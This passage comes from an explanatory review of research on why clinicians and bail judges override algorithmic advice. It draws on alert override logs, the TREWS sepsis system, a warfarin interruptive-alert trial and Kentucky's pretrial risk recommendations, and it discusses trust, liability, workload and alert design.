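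### From invented cases to real patients

Researchers choose how often the advice in these experiments is wrong. Patel's physicians saw errors in half of their cases, and the labels in the Vinas experiments were useless for every patient. A high rate of overreliance in such a test does not mean that overreliance is common on a ward where the aid is usually right. Similarly, most overrides will look like mistakes in a test where the AI is nearly always right.

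Laboratory experiments can show how people respond to good and bad advice, but *p* in the loss formula then depends on the mix of cases the researchers choose, and neither kind of error harms a patient. To estimate harm, a researcher would need to know how often doctors and the aid disagree in practice, which of them is usually right when they do, and how many wrong decisions injure someone. Not every wrong decision does, because a colleague may notice a wrong diagnosis in time or the patient may recover anyway.

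Written cases also leave out most of the private information that might justify an override. A doctor reading one can't see that the patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest, so experiments may make overrides look worse than they are. But experiments may also understate the harm of overrides, because participants give each case their full attention, while a doctor on a busy shift may dismiss a correct warning without reading it.

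Most experiments are also too short to show how people change as they get used to an aid. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and analysed more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for clots in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected only 12%, though some radiologists still rejected about half. Patient mortality did not change, but deaths are too crude a measure to reveal most diagnostic errors. The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned how accurate the AI was, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the rejected findings were real clots.

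## Logs, surveys and policy changes that show why advice is not followed

Raising people's trust in accurate advice could recover what is lost when they override it, if distrust is why they reject the advice and if following it more often improves results. Laboratory experiments are a poor test of both conditions, partly because participants don't risk being sued or voted out of office. Better evidence comes from the reasons people record when they override advice at work, and from laws, elections and software changes that made overriding easier or harder.

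### What clinicians enter when they override

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied 1,243 alerts at 15 primary care clinics. An alert appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and it recommended starting a drug or raising the dose. Before continuing, the doctor had to accept the advice, put it off until the next visit or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and put off another 14.6%.

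For 661 of the 742 overrides, doctors chose a reason that promised some other step, such as repeating the measurement or talking to the patient. The menu partly produced this result, since the only remaining choice was "other". The comments that doctors typed are more revealing, and the table sorts some of them by cause:

| Cause | What a doctor typed | What might change the decision |
|---|---|---|
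| Distrust | "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) | Evidence that the alert has the diagnosis right |
| Poor timing | "Never met him yet. This field is too early" | Showing the alert later in the visit |
| Workload | "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is an alert) | An alert that does not block other work |
| Liability | None of the published comments | Clear rules on who answers for a mistake |
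| Different aims | "permissive HTN" (deliberately tolerating high blood pressure) | Agreement on the target |
| Private information | "angioedema to ACE!" (a dangerous swelling caused by the recommended type of drug) | Nothing, if the doctor is right |

A doctor is unlikely to type a fear of being sued into a medical record, so the lack of such comments means little.

The log also overstates how much advice the doctors rejected. In a randomised trial of the alerts, 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw them received treatment in line with the advice, compared with 34.6% of the other patients. Blood pressure also fell further in the group with alerts. Doctors signed only about a third of the orders they placed through the alert window, so many must have closed it and then followed its advice.

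Intensive care prescribers at a large American teaching hospital could choose from six reasons for overriding a drug alert, of which "Inaccurate warning" was the closest to distrust. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) reports that only 22 of 493 prescribers chose it, for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%). Reviewers checked the 93 of these cases that involved doses, allergies or drug interactions, and agreed with the prescriber in 61 (66%). The prescribers were right about 40 of 48 allergy alerts and wrong about all 15 interaction alerts, most of which concerned drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm.

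If reviewers had disagreed equally often about the other 175, prescribers would have wrongly called an alert inaccurate in only about 90 of 26,501 overrides. This is a minimum for overrides caused by mistaken distrust, because prescribers could also override without giving a reason, and those who no longer believed the alerts would probably have chosen whatever closed the window fastest.

Even someone who trusted alerts completely would override many of those outside prescribing. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Eight of them accounted for at least 40% of all overrides in the first half of 2023. Staff overrode these eight about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for most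 other alerts.

A panel of more than 30 specialists concluded that four of the eight alerts existed to satisfy regulations, three were badly designed and one overlapped with other people's work. The most frequent alert, which appeared 303,166 times, reminded doctors to check a patient's home medicines. It appeared when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so the doctor could only dismiss it. Another alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Doctors' overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, although nobody had changed the alert's rules.

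### What earned clinicians' confidence in a sepsis alert

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians at five hospitals eventually evaluated 89% of alerts from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, whereas users of other systems typically respond to between 6% and 45%. TREWS achieved this rate without interrupting clinicians, who see an icon marking the patient and can ignore it.

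Emergency department staff were 22% more likely than others to evaluate an alert within three hours, and so were clinicians who had recently used the system. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert that quickly if their unit had received many alerts in the previous day. These patterns fit the idea that familiarity builds trust, but clinicians who already liked the system would also have used it more.

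The researchers also looked at 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had evaluated promptly and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). Dismissals were more common in the evening and at night, even after the researchers adjusted for the patients' condition, and they suggest that busy staff may have found dismissing an alert quicker than completing the paperwork. Dismissals were also more common when the patient lacked typical symptoms. Some may have been correct at the time, since clinicians were judging whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. Every patient in this analysis received antibiotics within a day anyway.

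In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. The clinicians had gained confidence in the system by watching how it behaved with different patients. Recommendations from colleagues and department heads also helped, as did studies that had tested it on patients like their own. They valued being able to question the developers and have the alerts adjusted. Most could not explain how the model worked and did not think an explanation would change their decisions.

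Much of that confidence came from improvements to the product. The hospital's previous sepsis alert followed simple rules and kept flagging patients after a doctor had decided they did not have sepsis. At clinicians' request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert. This gave up some early warning but let doctors check the advice at the bedside. Clinicians said that trial evidence might persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, as might dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient did have sepsis.

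People interviewed about a popular system at one hospital still relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it. One emergency doctor said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see". The interviews help explain why people accepted this system, but they cover only its users at that hospital and can't show how many overrides elsewhere come from distrust. Two of the researchers were also entitled to income from licensing the system.

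### Blame and the judge's decision

People may also depart from advice because of what could happen to them if they follow it and the outcome is bad. The selective outcomes problem gives judges a reason to be harsh, because the public can see only their lenient mistakes. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) makes this point and describes a Kentucky defendant who spent 83 days in jail because he could not pay $7,500 bail.

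Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Pretrial officers could already tell judges over the telephone whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law also recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law did not change how officers calculated risk, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

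After the change, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to pay bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Albright then examined defendants with scores close to 14, where high risk begins. Before the law, those just below 14 were 6.5 points more likely to avoid money bail than those at 14. Afterward, they were 12.7 points more likely. The recommendation therefore seems to have raised their chance of avoiding money bail by 6.2 points from a base of 16%, an increase of about 40%.

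Part of that increase might have come from judges who had not asked about risk before the law made it compulsory. Albright checked this at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The results implied that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

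Albright explains the effect by the cost to a judge of being wrong. Let *x* be the chance that a released defendant offends or misses court, *B* the blame the judge would receive, *y* the chance that a defendant who has to pay bail stays in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge then follows a simple rule:

**Demand money bail if *xB* > *yJ***

Suppose *x* is 0.2, *B* is 10, *y* is 0.5 and *J* is 3. The expected loss is 2 from releasing the defendant and 1.5 from demanding bail, so the judge demands bail. If a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature and *B* falls to 7, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 0.2.

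Judges also became more lenient in cases where the risk label could have given them almost no new information. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. But Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may have treated the law as an instruction about how lenient to be, or they may have disliked having to give a reason. In either case, they need not have thought the score was more accurate than before.

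According to the American Constitution Society (2018), release rates for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every state recommendation. These rates differ from the share of defendants who avoid money bail, because they include the many who pay it and go home.

Albright's data suggest that much of this shortfall came from a disagreement about aims. If the legislature had wanted to match the judges' existing leniency, it would have recommended release for scores below 4 instead of below 14. A judge could fully accept the score's ranking of defendants and still think that cutoff far too lenient, so making the score more credible would not settle the disagreement.

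### Liability when the advice raises an alarm

In Kentucky the advice protected judges from blame for being lenient. When a computer raises an alarm, fear of blame pushes people to accept it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis in the *BMJ*, gives the example of a doctor who examines a thyroid lump and judges it harmless, while an AI marks it as probably cancer. If the doctor follows the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

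American, European and World Health Organization guidance recommends that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who lack the time to find every error. Price (2026) also argues, in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, that physicians are poorly prepared to carry the final responsibility. Neither argument establishes how often liability changes a decision. If it often does, doctors may already accept too many of the AI's alarms, and encouraging them to trust the AI more could make that worse.

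Angelova and colleagues found that just before a contested election, when judges have more to fear, bail judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal shortly after the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

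The study by Angelova and colleagues could not have detected a small benefit, however. It covered 38,953 hearings but only 17 judges who faced re-election. The algorithm recommended detention for 20% of defendants, so if judges followed that advice ten percentage points more often, they would detain only another 2% of all defendants. In the main bail study, 29% of people released against advice committed misconduct. At that rate, the extra detentions would cut overall misconduct by about 0.6 points, which is very hard to detect. Judges would also detain more than two people who would not have committed misconduct for each one who would have.

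### An alert that almost blocked the order

A hospital can also raise adherence by making advice hard to refuse, whatever staff think of it. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial that they and colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals and published in 2010. It concerned warfarin and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together greatly increase the risk of bleeding. Brian Strom regarded this as one of the few drug interactions shown to matter, so the advice was better founded than most drug alerts.

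The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned them about the risk, or to an alert that stopped the order. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could override it only by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

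Clinicians did not order the drug again within ten minutes after 57% of the alerts. In the comparison group, the same was true for 13.5% of the occasions when the software would have raised an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

Four patients in the alert group had their treatment disrupted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it preventively. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The ethics board stopped the trial early because of these cases. It had initially questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure the alert would work and did not want to withhold it from the comparison group. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, reports that none of the four patients was harmed.

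The alerts involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delayed or missed treatment. If the alert group had responded like the comparison group, clinicians would have held back about 26 orders instead of 111. Patients averaged nearly four alerts each, so the 85 extra orders held back may represent about 23 patients spared the combination. By this rough estimate, the block did more good than harm only if the benefit of sparing one patient the combination exceeded about a sixth of the harm of one disrupted treatment. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had checked how many of the patients who received both drugs went on to bleed.

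The blood pressure alerts in Samal's study were also impossible to ignore, and they came with an order already ticked. In at least four cases, a doctor seems to have signed for a drug by mistake. One patient saw the drug listed on a visit summary and wrote to say they had never taken it.

### Removing poor alerts

Another way to raise adherence is to remove incorrect advice. Reviewers of overrides marked "Inaccurate warning" found several errors that a hospital could correct. One patient's record listed an allergy to the blood thinner heparin. The software listed salt water as an ingredient of heparin, so an order for potassium in salt water triggered an alert. Another patient's seafood allergy was recorded as an iodine allergy, which triggered a warning about a heart drug. Prescribers were right to dismiss these alerts, but staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries involved. The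 hospital's earlier software had offered to delete a wrong allergy when a prescriber overrode the alert.

The same study cites evidence that prescribers accept more alerts when hospitals grade drug interaction warnings by severity or change the doses that trigger them. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same list of interactions. Prescribers accepted 29% of interaction warnings at the hospital that graded them by severity and 10% at the hospital that treated them all alike.

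When a hospital removes useless alerts, some of the rise in the acceptance rate can come simply from having fewer alerts to count. Suppose doctors see 100 alerts, ten of them important, and accept five of those ten and none of the rest. They accept 5% of all alerts. If the hospital removes 60 useless ones, the rate rises to 12.5%, but patients are no safer, because the doctors still act on the same five.

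The two hospitals are therefore best compared on warnings of equal severity. Prescribers at the hospital that graded its warnings accepted all of the most severe ones, compared with 34% at the other hospital, but this was partly because the software did not let them proceed with the most dangerous combinations. They also accepted more of the moderately severe warnings, which is better evidence that they were paying attention, although the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

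### What a change of attitude could recover

None of these studies raised people's trust while leaving the advice, the workflow and the consequences of a mistake unchanged, so any estimate of how much each factor contributes to the loss is rough. For drug alerts, most of the possible improvement seems likely to come from better software. Prescribers rarely claim that an alert is wrong, they are usually right when they do, and many of the alerts they dismiss should not have appeared.

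The TREWS figures put a more definite upper limit on what changing clinicians' attitudes could achieve. More than half of the alerts on sepsis patients that were still unconfirmed after three hours had not yet been evaluated, and some of the others were dismissed reasonably or by overworked night staff. Changing attitudes would therefore probably recover well under half of the unconfirmed alerts, unless greater trust also led clinicians to open alerts sooner.

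Attitudes probably matter more when the advice is usually right and the person has time to consider it and little information that the aid lacks. The unjustified refusals at the Kenyan clinics come closest to meeting these conditions, and clinicians there left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching. The bail judges who detained people against advice may also have had much to gain from following it more often. But an institution would not want to push the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study to do so, because they seem to have used private information well.

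Feedback on individual decisions would be more useful in these settings than general appeals to trust the algorithm. A hospital could test such feedback by telling a random half of its clinicians what happened after the alerts they dismissed, including those they were right to dismiss, and comparing the two groups' later errors. Clinicians who learned that they were usually wrong to dismiss one type of alert could start following it while still rejecting the types they were right to reject.
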